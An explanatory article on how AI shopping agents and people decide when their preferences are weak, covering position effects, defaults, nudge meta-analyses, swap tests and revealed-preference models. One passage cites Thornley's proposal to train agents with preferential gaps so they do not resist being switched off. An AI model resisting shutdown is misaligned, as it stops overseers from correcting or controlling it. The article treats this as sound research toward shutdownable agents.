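# How AI agents choose when their preferences are weak or absent: framing, position and defaults

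## What does it mean for an agent to have a weak preference, or none?

An AI agent is a program that acts on a user's behalf, for example by reading web pages, filling in forms, running code or spending money. Most current agents use a large language model, a system that produces text one fragment at a time, to decide on each step. Many of these steps are choices that matter little, such as which of six free slots to book for a meeting. Such a choice is *underdetermined*, meaning that neither the user's instructions nor the model's own values (whatever it tends to favour without being told) settle it. The agent still picks an option, and whatever determines its pick is the *tie-breaker*. This may be the order of the list, a value that somebody filled in beforehand, or chance. Psychologists and economists had studied tie-breakers in people for decades before there were AI agents to test.

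A user tells an agent to "buy a good stapler" and says nothing more, and the agent must choose from eight staplers on a results page, in two rows of four. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) tested almost exactly this situation in a mock shop stocked with Amazon listings. Their prompt said that the shopper had no particular requirements and that the agent should judge what would suit a typical person. They shuffled the listings at random between runs. The three models they compared (Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all since replaced by newer models) never bought the Amazon Basics stapler or the Arrow. The models therefore had preferences that ruled out some of the staplers, but those preferences did not fully determine the choice. Across the eight kinds of product in the study, a listing's position on the page made a large difference to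 whether a model bought it.

### Five cases that look alike from outside

A preference ranks one thing against another from an agent's point of view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts with the claim that one thing is simply better than another. A machine's point of view is hard to inspect, so *The Shutdown Problem*, an essay by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, defines preferences by behavior. An agent lacks a preference between two options if it would sometimes choose one and sometimes the other. This definition can mislead when an agent chooses by position. An agent that always picks the top-left listing on a shopping page will buy the same stapler every day until the page changes, and an observer will think it prefers that stapler.

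Two of the eight might be a heavy steel stapler that can fasten forty sheets and a small, light one at half the price. If the agent buys the steel one, the purchase could have at least five different explanations.

The agent may have a *weak preference*, meaning that it ranks the steel stapler slightly higher. (This is the everyday sense. Economists use "weak preference" for "at least as good as", which includes ties.) Strictly speaking, a weak preference does settle the choice. We group it with the absence of a preference because a stray influence can easily override it, and because the two cannot be distinguished from a handful of purchases.

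The agent may instead be *indifferent*, meaning it holds the two options to be equally good. Or the options may be *incomparable* for it, meaning it ranks neither above the other but doesn't rank them as equal either. The distinction matters when the price changes, as the next part explains.

The agent may also be *uncertain about its own preference*. Its values rank the two staplers, and it would favour the steel one if it considered how long each will last, but it has not done so.

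In the remaining case, *the user has a preference but never stated it*. If the stapler is for a travel bag, the small one is right and the steel one is a mistake. The agent can't infer this from its values or instructions, but one question to the user would reveal it. Asking wouldn't help the agent choose between two staplers that were equally good.

### The small-improvement test

The standard way to tell indifference from incomparability is to improve one option slightly and see whether the agent then prefers it. In the best-known example, from the philosopher Joseph Raz in 1986, a person is choosing between a career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* traces earlier versions of the idea, applied to preferences, to Leonard Savage in 1954 and R. Duncan Luce in 1958. Ruth Chang named it the "Small-Improvement Argument",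 and her *The Possibility of Parity* (2002) works through a case with law and philosophy.

Suppose the details of the two careers, one in law and one in philosophy, are such that neither seems better than the other. Adding $1,000 to the lawyer's pay makes the legal career better than it was. If the original legal career had been exactly as good as the philosophy career, the improved one would have to be better than philosophy too. Yet hardly anyone torn between the two would take $1,000 as settling the choice. So the original careers were not equally good, and neither was better.

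The same test works on staplers. If two sellers offer the identical steel stapler and one takes a dollar off, an agent that was indifferent between them will now choose the cheaper offer. If the choice is between the steel stapler and the small light one, taking a dollar off the steel one may not settle it. Chang holds that every comparison of this kind is made in some respect, such as "goodness as a career", which may be no more than a list of relevant considerations. "A good stapler" is a similarly loose respect, because it combines sturdiness, size and price without specifying how to trade one against another. A short instruction can therefore easily produce incomparable options where a longer one ("the cheapest that takes twenty sheets") would not.

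Chang uses an example about taste to answer the objection that the torn chooser merely can't tell whether one career is better or the two are equally good. Someone may judge that a cup of coffee tastes neither better nor worse to her than a cup of jasmine tea, and that a slightly more fragrant tea would still not taste better than the coffee. She is the authority on how things taste to her, so there is no hidden fact for her to have missed. The argument is persuasive for people judging drinks, but it applies poorly to a language model, because nobody has shown that a model has comparable authority over its own leanings.

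Another version of Chang's argument does not rely on such authority. It uses a series of legal careers, each paying a dollar more than the last, that runs from one clearly worse than philosophy to one clearly better. Chang finds it plausible that, for options this different, a single dollar can never turn a worse career into a better one. Some career in the series must then be neither worse nor better than philosophy. It cannot be equally good either, because then fifty cents less would make it worse and fifty cents more would make it better, so a one-dollar difference would turn a worse career into a better one, contrary to the assumption.

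Philosophers disagree about how to interpret the test's results. John Broome attributes these cases to vagueness in the word "better". Chang argues that the options are comparable through a fourth relation, being "on a par". Most sides agree that such options are not plainly equal and that a small discount need not settle the choice, and this agreement matters more than the dispute for an agent choosing on a shop page.

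When this test is applied to an AI agent, the agent may ignore an improvement because the options are incomparable or because it didn't notice the improvement. Allouah and colleagues ran trials in which one listing was cheaper and otherwise identical to the rest, so incomparability couldn't explain a failure to choose it. When the discount was 1%, Claude Sonnet 3.5, an older model, missed the cheaper listing in more than 63% of trials, and GPT-4o did so in more than 25%. An agent's failure to respond to a small improvement is therefore weak evidence of incomparability unless we know that the agent reliably notices such improvements.

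Thornley's essay uses the same test but calls any improvement to an option a "sweetening". An agent that is indifferent between two options will prefer either one after any sweetening of it, whereas an agent with a "preferential gap" between them will still lack a preference after some sweetenings. A designer may want an agent to lack some preferences. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between courses of events of the same length, so that they do not resist being switched off.

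### Choosing, picking and Buridan's ass

The usual terms come from *Picking and Choosing*, a 1977 article by Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser. People *choose* when differences in their preferences determine what they take, and *pick* when their preferences are symmetrical and they take one option for no reason. The article's standard example of picking is taking an item from a supermarket shelf. Sunstein writes in *Picking vs. Choosing* that "life is pervaded by picking".

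The limiting case of weak preference is Buridan's ass, a hungry donkey that stands midway between two identical piles of hay and starves because nothing inclines it toward either. The story is named after the fourteenth-century philosopher Jean Buridan, but al-Ghazali had earlier described a man facing two equally tempting dates. Ulatowski, in *Future Intentions, Plans, and the Problem of Buridan's Ass*, reduces it to three conditions: the agent can take only one option, prefers neither to the other, and would rather have one of them than nothing. The last condition makes starving absurd. Whether picking is also rational, and how an agent should pick, are separate questions.

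*Don't Be an Ass* (Champagne, 2015) treats choosing between two identical soup cans and choosing between a soup can and a banana as the same problem, provided that the agent wants both options equally. The small-improvement test is a reason to treat them differently. Taking a cent off one can is enough to decide between two identical cans, but it may not be enough to decide between a can and a banana. For most of the eight staplers, the choice is more like the one between the can and the banana.

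Jon Elster, a social theorist, supposed that something like the visual prominence of one option causes an agent to pick it. Champagne objects that such a cause turns picking back into choosing. It seems better to follow Stone (2014), who holds in *Non-Reasoned Decision-Making* that all behaviour has causes but only some of those causes are reasons. On this view, a model that takes the top-left stapler because it is top-left has still picked it, and an experimenter can find the cause by moving the listings around.

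### The agent's values and the user's

A shopping agent buys for somebody else, so both the user's preferences and the model's matter, and either can leave the choice open. When the user has no preference, the model's leanings shape the choice. Allouah and colleagues had models choose among eight fitness watches for the same customer, who stated no preference. Claude Sonnet 4 bought the Fitbit Inspire 45% of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each bought it only about 25% of the time.

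When the user has a preference but hasn't stated it, the agent's situation resembles an example from the 1977 article that Ben-Menahem (2020) recounts in *Changing one's mind*. Two doors look the same, and a treasure lies behind one of them. It makes sense to open either at random, even though a great deal depends on which one is opened, whereas nothing depends on which of two identical cans someone takes. Ben-Menahem's remaining example is a traveller who could find reasons to prefer one hotel by comparing them, but picks one to save effort. An agent that skims eight stapler listings and takes a plausible one may be doing the same, except that it saves its own effort and the user has to use the stapler.

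### How a model turns probabilities into an action

A language model cannot starve between two piles of hay, because of the way it produces text. It takes in everything so far (the instruction, the page, its own notes) and gives a score to every fragment that could come next. A fragment, or *token*, is a word or part of one. A formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i) / T) / Σ exp(z(j) / T)

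Here z(i) is the score of fragment i, the sum runs over all the fragments, and T is the *temperature*, a number the operator usually sets. The software around the model then either draws a fragment at random according to these probabilities or takes the most likely one. It adds the fragment to the text and repeats the process. Once the text contains a complete command, such as "add to cart" with a listing number, the software carries it out.

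Suppose, for simplicity, that one fragment names the stapler and that there are only two staplers to choose from, with scores of 2.1 and 2.0. At a temperature of 1, the model buys the higher-scoring one about 52% of the time. At 0.1, it does so about 73% of the time, and if the program always takes the most likely fragment, it does so every time. The same small gap in scores can therefore look like indifference or a strong preference, depending on a setting unrelated to the staplers.

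The probabilities always add up to one, so the model produces some fragment of text whether or not any reason favours it. Anything in the prompt, including the order of the listings, can have produced the gap between the scores. Agents that reason at length before they act generate that reasoning in the same way, and a chance word early on can influence the final choice. The shop prompt of Allouah and colleagues also required the agent to explain what made its chosen product superior, so an explanation will appear even when the agent picked without a reason.

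Their analysis uses a formula of the same shape, with variables such as price, rating and position in place of the scores. They fitted it to the purchases afterwards as a statistical summary, and it does not describe the computation inside the models.

### Frames, defaults, position effects and forced choices

A *frame* is any feature of how a choice is presented that leaves the options themselves unchanged. "Buy a good stapler" and "don't buy a bad stapler" are two frames for the same eight products. An "Overall Pick" badge doesn't count as a frame, because it is the shop's opinion of a product and a sensible buyer may give it some weight. Order can also carry information if the shop sorts by quality, so random shuffling matters in an experiment.

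A *default* is the option or value that takes effect unless the agent changes it, such as a quantity box already set to 1 or standard delivery already ticked. The agent has to select the top-left stapler to buy it, but can accept a default without considering the alternatives.

A *position effect* is a change in how often an agent chooses an option, caused only by where the option appears. Allouah and colleagues estimate that Claude Sonnet 4 was about 3.4 times as likely to buy a product in the top row as an identical one directly beneath it. All three models favoured the top row, but they differed in which columns they favoured. GPT-4.1 leaned strongly towards the first column and Claude Sonnet 4 towards the middle two. Order, defaults, labels and highlighting together make up the *choice architecture* of a page.

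A *forced choice* is a task that accepts only one of the listed options as an answer. *Better than Your Teacher* (2024) gives a typical example, a prompt telling a shopping agent that it "MUST choose action from the list of candidate_actions". A model can in principle write "either will do" or "what is it for?", but in a forced choice the surrounding program can't use these replies, so the agent that would have asked about the travel bag has to guess.

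## Why do defaults and order sway people, and when do they sway them most?

The best-known evidence on defaults concerns organ donation. In 2003 the behavioural scientists Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked 161 people online to imagine that they had just moved to a new state. One group was told that residents were not donors unless they signed up, and another that residents were donors unless they withdrew. A third group had no default and had to choose yes or no. Switching from the default took one click. Of the people who started as non-donors, 42% ended up as donors, compared with 82% of those who started as donors and 79% of those who had to choose.

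Making donation the default therefore changed very little, while making non-donation the default stopped almost half of the people who would otherwise have said yes. Few of them can have firmly wanted to donate, because they could have changed the answer with one click.

Johnson and Goldstein also compared European countries. The share of people counted as donors ran from 4% in Denmark to 28% in the Netherlands where people had to sign up, and from 86% in Sweden to over 99% in Austria where the law presumed consent. The Netherlands had posted more than 12 million letters asking its citizens to register. The high figures under presumed consent include everybody who never objected, even people who never thought about it. The gap in actual donations was far smaller. After allowing for religion, education and transplant infrastructure, Johnson and Goldstein estimated 16.4 donors per million people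 under presumed consent and 14.1 without it. Families can still object, and hospitals need the staff and equipment to use an organ. A later review of the field evidence, *Does changing defaults save lives?* (2019), treats presumed consent as one factor among many.

Pensions offer a cleaner comparison, because one employer changed the default and left most of the scheme alone. In April 1998 a large American health care and insurance company began automatically enrolling new employees in its 401(k), a retirement account into which employees pay part of their wages. Employees could leave the plan or change their settings at any time. Madrian and Shea (2000), in *The Power of Suggestion*, compared people hired in the year after the change with people hired in the year before it, when each group had worked there for 3 to 15 months. Participation was 86% in the later group and 37% in the earlier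 one.

The company had set the default contribution at 3% of pay, and 76% of the participants hired under the new system contributed exactly that. Among participants hired earlier, only about 10% did, and the most popular rate was 6%. Madrian and Shea estimated that about 12% of employees contributed 3% because of the default but would probably have saved at another rate without it. Automatic enrolment had brought in an extra 48.5% of employees, and 4.4% of the earlier group had chosen 3% unprompted. If all the extra savers had stayed at 3% and everyone else had chosen as before, 52.9% of employees would have contributed at that rate, but 65.1% did. Choi, Laibson and colleagues, in *For Better or For Worse*, found much the same at three more firms, with participation above 85% and savers clustering at a low default rate.

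### How large is the average effect?

Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, pooled 58 datasets covering 73,675 people. Each dataset compared making an option the default with making people opt in to it. They put the results on one scale using Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. The average effect was d = 0.68, or about 27 percentage points in studies with a yes-or-no outcome.

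The variation between datasets matters at least as much as the average effect. Forty-six datasets showed a clear effect in the expected direction, ten showed no clear effect, and in two, people were less likely to choose an option when it was the default. Chance differences between samples could account for only about 2% of the variation, so 0.68 is a poor prediction of a new default's effect.

These averages also depend on which studies journals publish. This became a matter of public dispute over *nudges*, changes to choice architecture that steer people without removing any option. Defaults are one kind of nudge, and reminders and social comparisons are others. Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2021), in *The effectiveness of nudging*, combined more than 450 effects from over 200 studies and reported an average of d = 0.45, which they later corrected to 0.43. For defaults alone, they found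 0.62. Their own checks showed that small studies tended to report the largest effects, as one would expect if small studies with disappointing results stayed unpublished. When they assumed severe publication selection, their estimate for all nudges fell to 0.03.

Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, took that possibility more seriously. They averaged many statistical models of how studies might be selected for publication, giving most weight to those that predicted the data best, and estimated an average effect of 0.04. For "structure" nudges, the group that includes defaults, the estimate was 0.12, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.43, and the data favoured neither an effect nor its absence. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues, in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, tried three other corrections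 and found averages between −0.01 and 0.08, but they named defaults as an exception to the conclusion in their title. The debate has since moved to particular fields. Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026), in *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*, were as pessimistic about climate programmes as Maier and colleagues were about nudges.

*What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026), a post on the statistics blog Replication Index, points out that the models used to correct for publication bias assume a symmetrical, bell-shaped spread of true effects. Under that assumption, an average effect near zero means that about as many nudges backfire as succeed. Since 91% of the published estimates are positive, the models imply that many failures went unpublished. Those failures may exist, or most nudges may do almost nothing while a few do a lot.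 The published estimates alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right. A method that doesn't assume symmetry gives an average true effect of 0.37 for the positive results.

That last number averages only the results in the hoped-for direction, so it would be above zero even if successes and failures cancelled out. For example, if effects followed a bell curve centred on zero, with the spread estimated in one of the models, the positive half would average about 0.4. The reanalysis is therefore good evidence that some nudges work, but we can learn little from it about what a typical nudge achieves.

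The case is stronger for defaults. Jachimowicz and colleagues checked for gaps in the published record and found that, if anything, larger effects were missing, though they warn that such checks are unreliable when studies differ this much. The pension results don't depend on a pooled average, and selective publication seems unlikely to explain both a 49-point difference in one company's payroll records and similar participation at three others.

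### Advice, effort or a reference point

Johnson and Goldstein suggested three reasons why a default might sway people. They may take it as advice from whoever set it. Keeping it saves them the effort of switching and of deciding what they want. Or it may serve as a reference point, so that they treat the preselected option as something they already have and feel a loss when they give it up. *Default pull* also lists inattention, since people who never notice the question keep the default too.

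McKenzie, Liersch and Finkelstein tested the first idea in *Recommendations Implicit in Policy Defaults* (2006). They found that people who were willing to donate their organs were more likely to think enrolment should be the default. Other participants learned which default a policymaker had set for organ donation or a retirement plan, and inferred what the policymaker thought people should do. That inference is reasonable, given the first finding. A carefully chosen default resembles the "Overall Pick" badge on a shopping page. A preregistered replication with 602 Americans, *People make inferences from policy decisions regarding default options*, reproduced the results of all three studies it repeated. Madrian and Shea likewise concluded that many employees had taken the 3% rate and the accompanying fund as investment advice.

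Participants in the replication also saw a default of not enrolling as closer to having no default than a default of enrolling was. If implied advice were the whole explanation, the non-donor default group in Johnson and Goldstein's organ-donation experiment should have resembled the group with no default, but the donor default group did instead. Advice probably contributes to default effects, but it doesn't account for that result.

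The evidence on effort is patchier. Switching took only one click in the donation experiment, yet the default still made a 40-point difference, so a default can sway people even when switching takes almost no effort. Deciding still takes effort, though. Jachimowicz and colleagues had two trained coders rate how strongly each study's design involved each of the three mechanisms. Defaults had larger effects where the coders saw an implied recommendation or a sense of the status quo, but the difficulty of switching made no measurable difference. They caution against reading much into the result on difficulty, because few of the studies varied it. Governments do vary it. Chile, for example, went from letting people opt out of donation by ticking a box to requiring a notarised statement. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge*, which pooled a wider set of studies, found that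 interventions that changed the effort of an action had the largest average effect of six types (0.52, against 0.28 overall).

Dinner, Johnson and colleagues (2011), in *Partitioning Default Effects*, tried to measure all three mechanisms in one situation. Participants imagined that a contractor had just renovated their home and fitted 18 light bulbs. Some read that the bulbs were incandescent, which are cheap but waste electricity, and others read that they were compact fluorescent, which cost more but use less electricity. The contractor would swap them for the other type without charging for labour. In the first experiment, 44% chose incandescent bulbs when those were already installed, compared with 20% when fluorescent bulbs were installed.

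Before choosing, people wrote down their thoughts. They listed more points in favour of the installed bulb, and listed them earlier, and this difference statistically accounted for the default's effect on choice. Dinner and colleagues explain this with query theory, which holds that people make decisions by asking themselves questions in sequence, and that answering the first makes it harder to recall material for the second. On this account, a default affects choice by determining which question people ask first.

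The last of the three experiments controlled the order of people's thoughts to test whether those thoughts cause the choice or merely accompany it. The default shifted choices by 39 percentage points when people had to consider the case for the installed bulb first, but by only 7 points when they had to start with the case for the other bulb, a difference too small to distinguish from zero in a sample of 126. This is the most direct evidence for any of the three mechanisms, although it comes from a single hypothetical renovation.

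In the same experiments, people were asked whether they had chosen what the contractor seemed to want, and their answers did not predict whether they kept the default. This is only weak evidence against the advice explanation, because it depends on people knowing why they chose as they did, and an experiment with stockings gives reason to doubt that they do.

### Order in shops and on ballots

A position in a list usually implies no recommendation, so it is a purer tie-breaker than a default. In a classic demonstration, reported in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row in a store and asked passing shoppers which was the best quality. Shoppers chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when asked, nearly everyone denied that it could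 have played a part.

Nisbett and Wilson suspected that shoppers examined the stockings from left to right and, out of a habit of looking around before buying, held off until they reached the later ones. If so, the effect came from the order of inspection. These shoppers also differed slightly from someone who takes one of two soup cans without caring which, because they believed that one pair was better and were trying to find it.

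On ballots, the advantage generally goes to the first name rather than a later one, possibly because voters can stop reading once they find an acceptable candidate. Joanne Miller and Jon Krosnick studied Ohio's 1992 elections in *The Impact of Candidate Name Order on Election Outcomes* (1998). Ohio rotated the names from precinct to precinct, so the researchers could compare each candidate's results across positions. They found an order effect in 48% of 118 races, and candidates gained about 2.5 percentage points on average from being first.

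Daniel Ho and Kosuke Imai used an even better natural experiment in *Estimating Causal Effects of Ballot Order from a Randomized Natural Experiment* (2008). California shuffles the alphabet, lists candidates for statewide office in that order, and then rotates the list across districts. Using elections from 1978 to 2002, Ho and Imai found no detectable effect on major-party candidates in general elections, although earlier researchers had reported large ones. In primaries, major-party candidates gained one to three percentage points from being listed first. Some minor-party candidates doubled their share of the vote, though from a very low base.

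### Do weaker preferences make people easier to sway?

If position and defaults act as tie-breakers, they should matter most where people have the least information. Ballots are a good test because they list both famous and obscure candidates. Miller and Krosnick found larger ballot-order effects in races that had received little publicity, in races with no incumbent, and where the ballot didn't show the candidates' parties. Ho and Imai found a similar pattern. Effects were larger in primaries, where all the candidates belong to the same party and the label doesn't help voters choose, than in general elections, where voters mostly know which party they favour. Among the major types of race, the effects were largest in nonpartisan contests, which give voters no party label, at about three points.

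However, these comparisons vary how much voters know, and a voter who knows nothing about two candidates for a minor office isn't necessarily indifferent. Ten minutes with their records might produce a firm preference. The ballot studies support the claim for people who haven't worked out what they want, but provide much less evidence about people who have examined two options and found them equally good.

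Experience with a decision might offer the same protection as knowledge of the candidates. Åsa Löfgren and colleagues, in *Are Experienced People Affected by a Pre-Set Default Option?* (2012), tested this on environmental economists, whose work made them familiar with carbon offsets. When registering for a conference, the economists could pay to offset the emissions from their flights. The default on the registration form varied, but it made no significant difference. The experiment had no group of novices, so the contrast with inexperienced choosers depends on studies of other decisions. The economists may also have resisted the default because they recognised it as one.

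Pension data are limited evidence that defaults sway people most when their preferences are weak, because low participation is a poor measure of weak preference. Before automatic enrolment, participation among recent hires ranged from 13% to 68% across pay bands, and afterwards it ranged from 80% to 95%. The change was greatest where the fewest people had joined on their own. But a band that starts at 68% has less room to rise, and some low-paid employees may have stayed out for a good reason, such as needing the money for rent.

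Jachimowicz and colleagues found that defaults had larger effects on consumer purchases than elsewhere, and smaller effects on environmental choices. They suggest that people may feel less strongly about what they buy than about the environment, but they had no data on preference strength and propose the question for future studies. They also distinguish how strong a preference is from how important the decision is, which seems right. Employees may care a great deal about their retirement and still have no view on whether to contribute 3% or 6%. In the pension studies, people followed the default even though the stakes were high. Some employees did so despite having some inclination of their own, as shown by the 12% who moved to the default from another rate.

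Other findings don't fit a simple rule that defaults sway people most when their preferences are weakest. In *The Limits of Defaults*, White and colleagues (2021) ran four experiments, one with a nationally representative sample, and varied how long people had to decide. Making the desired action the default gave it a clear advantage when people had little time, but a trivial one or none when they had more. Time can therefore change a default's effect even when people start with the same preferences. One way to reconcile this with the ballot results is that people use the extra time to form a preference and then no longer need the default.

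The review *Emotion Beyond Bias* reports that people were equally susceptible to nudges whether they decided automatically or deliberately, and whether or not they were told about the nudge. They were more susceptible when they already wanted the option it favoured. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people with no preference at all are the easiest to sway. Nudges may often help people act on a weak preference they already have, rather than make the decision for people who have none.

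Averages across a group can hide both patterns. *When in Doubt, Follow the Crowd?* notes in its introduction that a small average effect may mean that a nudge works on some individuals and not others. In most of the studies above, a default that switched the choices of a tenth of people and didn't affect the rest would look the same as one that raised everyone's probability of choosing the default option by ten percentage points.

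The claim therefore holds up best when "weak" means that a person has not yet formed a preference between the options on offer. It holds up less well when "weak" means that the person cares little about the choice, or that the options really are equally good.

### Preferences that people construct as they choose

Many psychologists doubt that people have a finished preference before they are asked for one. In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), Paul Slovic argued that people often build their preferences while answering a question, and that the form of the question affects what they build. His main evidence was the preference reversal. Researchers offered people two bets of similar value, one with a good chance of a modest win and the other with a small chance of a large one. Many people chose the safer bet but set a higher selling price on the riskier one. People seem to focus on the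 chance of winning when they choose and on the amount when they set a price. If they were consulting a stored ranking of the two bets, they would favor the same bet both times.

In an earlier experiment, from 1975, Slovic had people adjust one of two options until they judged the two equal in value, and later asked them to choose between them. The tie did not hold when the task changed from matching to choosing. People consistently chose the option that was better on the attribute they considered more important, whereas their choices should have split roughly evenly if they valued the options equally.

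In *"Coherent Arbitrariness"* (2003), Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec showed business students six products, including wines, chocolates and computer accessories. Each student treated the last two digits of their social security number as a price in dollars, said whether they would buy each product at that price, and then stated the most they would pay, knowing that a real sale might follow. Students whose numbers fell in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for a cordless keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered $16.

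The same students ranked the products consistently. Nearly all offered more for the keyboard than for a trackball, and more for the rare wine than for the ordinary one. This pattern, in which an irrelevant number influences a person's first valuation and later ones stay consistent with it, is called coherent arbitrariness. An observer who saw only the later answers would find sensible differences between products and could easily conclude that the students had known what each was worth.

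The effect also appeared with something the participants had just experienced, so unfamiliarity with the goods can't fully explain it. In another of their experiments, people heard an unpleasant noise through headphones and said whether they would listen again for 10 cents or, in another group, for 50 cents. They then named the lowest payment they would accept for noises of different lengths. The 50-cent group asked for about 60 cents on average and the 10-cent group for about 40, though both wanted more for longer noises. The size of this effect is in doubt, because Zacharias Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List repeated the experiment in *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer* (2014) and found a much smaller difference, which they could not distinguish from chance.

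## How can a real preference be told from a tie-breaker?

The researchers could see that the social security numbers influenced the students' prices only by comparing students with different numbers. A *swap test* applies the same idea to the order of a list. An experimenter gives an agent the same choice twice, reversing the order of the options the second time. If the agent buys the steel stapler both times, its choice depends on the product. If it buys whichever stapler is listed first, position is the tie-breaker.

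*Order averaging* pools the answers from both orders, so an agent that always takes the first option will choose each option 50% of the time, whatever it prefers. For this reason, *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), a study of how language models choose between pairs of texts, also separates pairs that a model decided the same way in both orders from those it decided by position. Across 27 runs, the rate of choosing the first text ranged from 11% (GPT-3.5 judging film summaries) to 92% (Llama 3.1 70B judging product descriptions). When GPT-3.5 repeated one set of comparisons on the same day, it chose the first text 11% of the time in one run and 49% in the other, so a single swap may not reveal a stable habit.

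Choosing by position can also look like a preference. Llama 3.1 70B chose model-written product descriptions about 20 percentage points less often when it had written them itself than when another model had. This looked like a dislike of its own writing, but it had decided 72% of the pairs containing its own text by position, compared with 26% of the other pairs. Among the pairs it decided by content, it chose its own text 2 points more often than other models' text.

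Most tests of language models also label the options with letters. If the first option is always "A", a model that answers "A" in both orders may favour either the first position or the letter. *GYROval* (2026) cites earlier work in which 43 models favoured "A" even when researchers shuffled the answers, and *From Retrieval to Weights* (2026) cites experiments that trace such preferences mainly to the letters. To separate the two effects, an experimenter has to vary letters and positions independently.

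A swap test rules out only the frame it varies. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) lists alphabetical order among the influences on models' comparisons, and suggests that asking "Which item would you select first?" may strengthen that influence. An agent that favours the alphabetically earlier brand will buy the same stapler in both orders, and so pass the swap test, even if it has no preference between the staplers themselves.

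Ten options can be ordered in over 3.6 million ways, so researchers use a balanced set. In a Latin square, ten orders are enough to put every option in every place once. *CCD-Bench* (2025) used this design to give 17 models 2,182 dilemmas, each with ten answers that reflected different cultures. When models chose the answer linked to Confucian Asia, it was in first place 15.6% of the time, compared with 10% for an even spread. Balancing the orders stops a leaning towards first place from favouring any one answer, though it doesn't remove the leaning.

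### Three formal models of framed choice

Economists have worked out what an observer may conclude when choices depend on the frame. Salant and Rubinstein (2008), in *(A, f)*, write a choice as c(A, f), where A is the set of options and f is the frame. They then collect every option that the agent chooses under at least one frame:

C(A) = {x : c(A, f) = x for some frame f}

Suppose an agent is offered a steel stapler and a light one, shown in both orders, and C(A) is the set of staplers it buys in at least one order. If it always buys the steel one, C(A) = {steel}. If it always buys whichever is listed on top, C(A) = {steel, light}, because each stapler is on top in one of the orders.

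An agent can produce the second result without being indifferent, as an example from Salant and Rubinstein shows. Suppose an agent scores the steel stapler 9, the light one 7 and a flimsy one 2, and buys the first on the list that scores above 5. It will buy the steel or the light stapler, whichever comes first, and never the flimsy one. An observer who ignores the order will see the same purchases as from an agent that is indifferent between the two good staplers. But this agent scores them differently, and a shop would serve it better by listing the steel one first.

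Another example gives the default a bonus. The agent keeps the default x if u(x) + β(x) is at least as large as the value u of every other option, and otherwise takes the option with the highest u. Suppose u is 5 for the steel stapler and 4 for the light one, and the bonus β is 2. The agent will keep whichever stapler is already in the basket, even though it ranks the steel one higher. If the light stapler were worth only 2, the agent would switch from it to the steel one, because 2 + 2 is less than 5. In this model, a preference is weak relative to a frame if the frame's bonus is large enough to override it.

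*Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) sets out what can safely be concluded without knowing the agent's procedure. An option x is *unambiguously chosen* over y, written x P\* y, if the agent never chooses y when x is available, under any frame. The agent that buys the first acceptable stapler unambiguously chooses both the steel and light staplers over the flimsy one. The steel and light staplers remain unranked because the agent sometimes buys each when the other is available. Bernheim and Rangel write this as I\*, which records conflicting choices without implying that the agent values the two equally.

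P\* has no cycles. Suppose that a P\* b, b P\* c and c P\* a, and that the agent must choose one of the three. It can't choose b because a is available, c because b is available, or a because c is available, so the cycle is impossible. An observer can therefore use P\* to look for improvements even when the agent's choices are otherwise erratic.

The "never" condition is hard to apply to language models. When the software draws each fragment of text at random, even a very unlikely answer will eventually appear, and one such choice is enough to cancel a P\* ranking. An experimenter can ignore choices that occur in, say, fewer than 1% of runs, but the ranking then depends partly on that threshold. Bernheim and Rangel allow an analyst to exclude some choices, such as those made in confusion, but ask for the reasons to be explicit and, where possible, objective.

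Both of these methods require observing the same agent under several frames. Goldin and Reck (2020), in *Revealed-Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, deal with the common case in which each person chooses only once. In their example, an internet company wants permission to use its customers' data. 40% of customers give permission when they have to opt in, and 65% do when they have to opt out.

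Anyone who gives permission when refusal is the default has chosen against the frame. So has anyone who refuses when permission is the default, which 35% do. If the default never pushes anyone in the opposite direction, these people would have made the same choice under either frame. If the company also assigned customers to the two policies at random, 40% + 35% = 75% of all customers are consistent, and the share of those who favour giving permission is

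0.40 / (0.40 + 0.35) ≈ 53%

The method assumes that consistent people choose what they really prefer. It says nothing directly about the other 25%, whose choices the default decided.

Goldin and Reck applied this to the company whose pension scheme Madrian and Shea had studied. Their somewhat different sample had participation rates of 49.1% before the change and 85.9% after it, which implies that 63.2% of employees were consistent and that 77.7% of those preferred to be enrolled. Their estimate for everyone else was 71% if they assumed that inconsistent employees resembled consistent ones of the same age, sex, race and income, but 56% in a model where people stick with the default because they have little to gain by switching.

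The method could be useful for a shop's records, where each agent visits once and sees one page. In an experiment, rerunning the same agent under every frame is usually better. The method relies on the frame pushing every agent the same way. If some agents favour the first listing and others the last, the estimate moves towards 50%.

### Does answering "A" both times express indifference?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether language models have consistent values. They gave 23 models pairs drawn from 500 described outcomes and asked which the model would prefer, telling it to respond with only "A" or "B". They usually asked each question ten times, repeated it with the outcomes reversed, and averaged over both orders. They then fitted a formula in which the value of each outcome x varies around a mean μ(x) with variance σ²(x):

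P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

Here Φ turns the gap into a probability, so equal means give 50%. The formula fitted larger models better, and the largest almost never preferred outcome A to B, B to C, and C to A.

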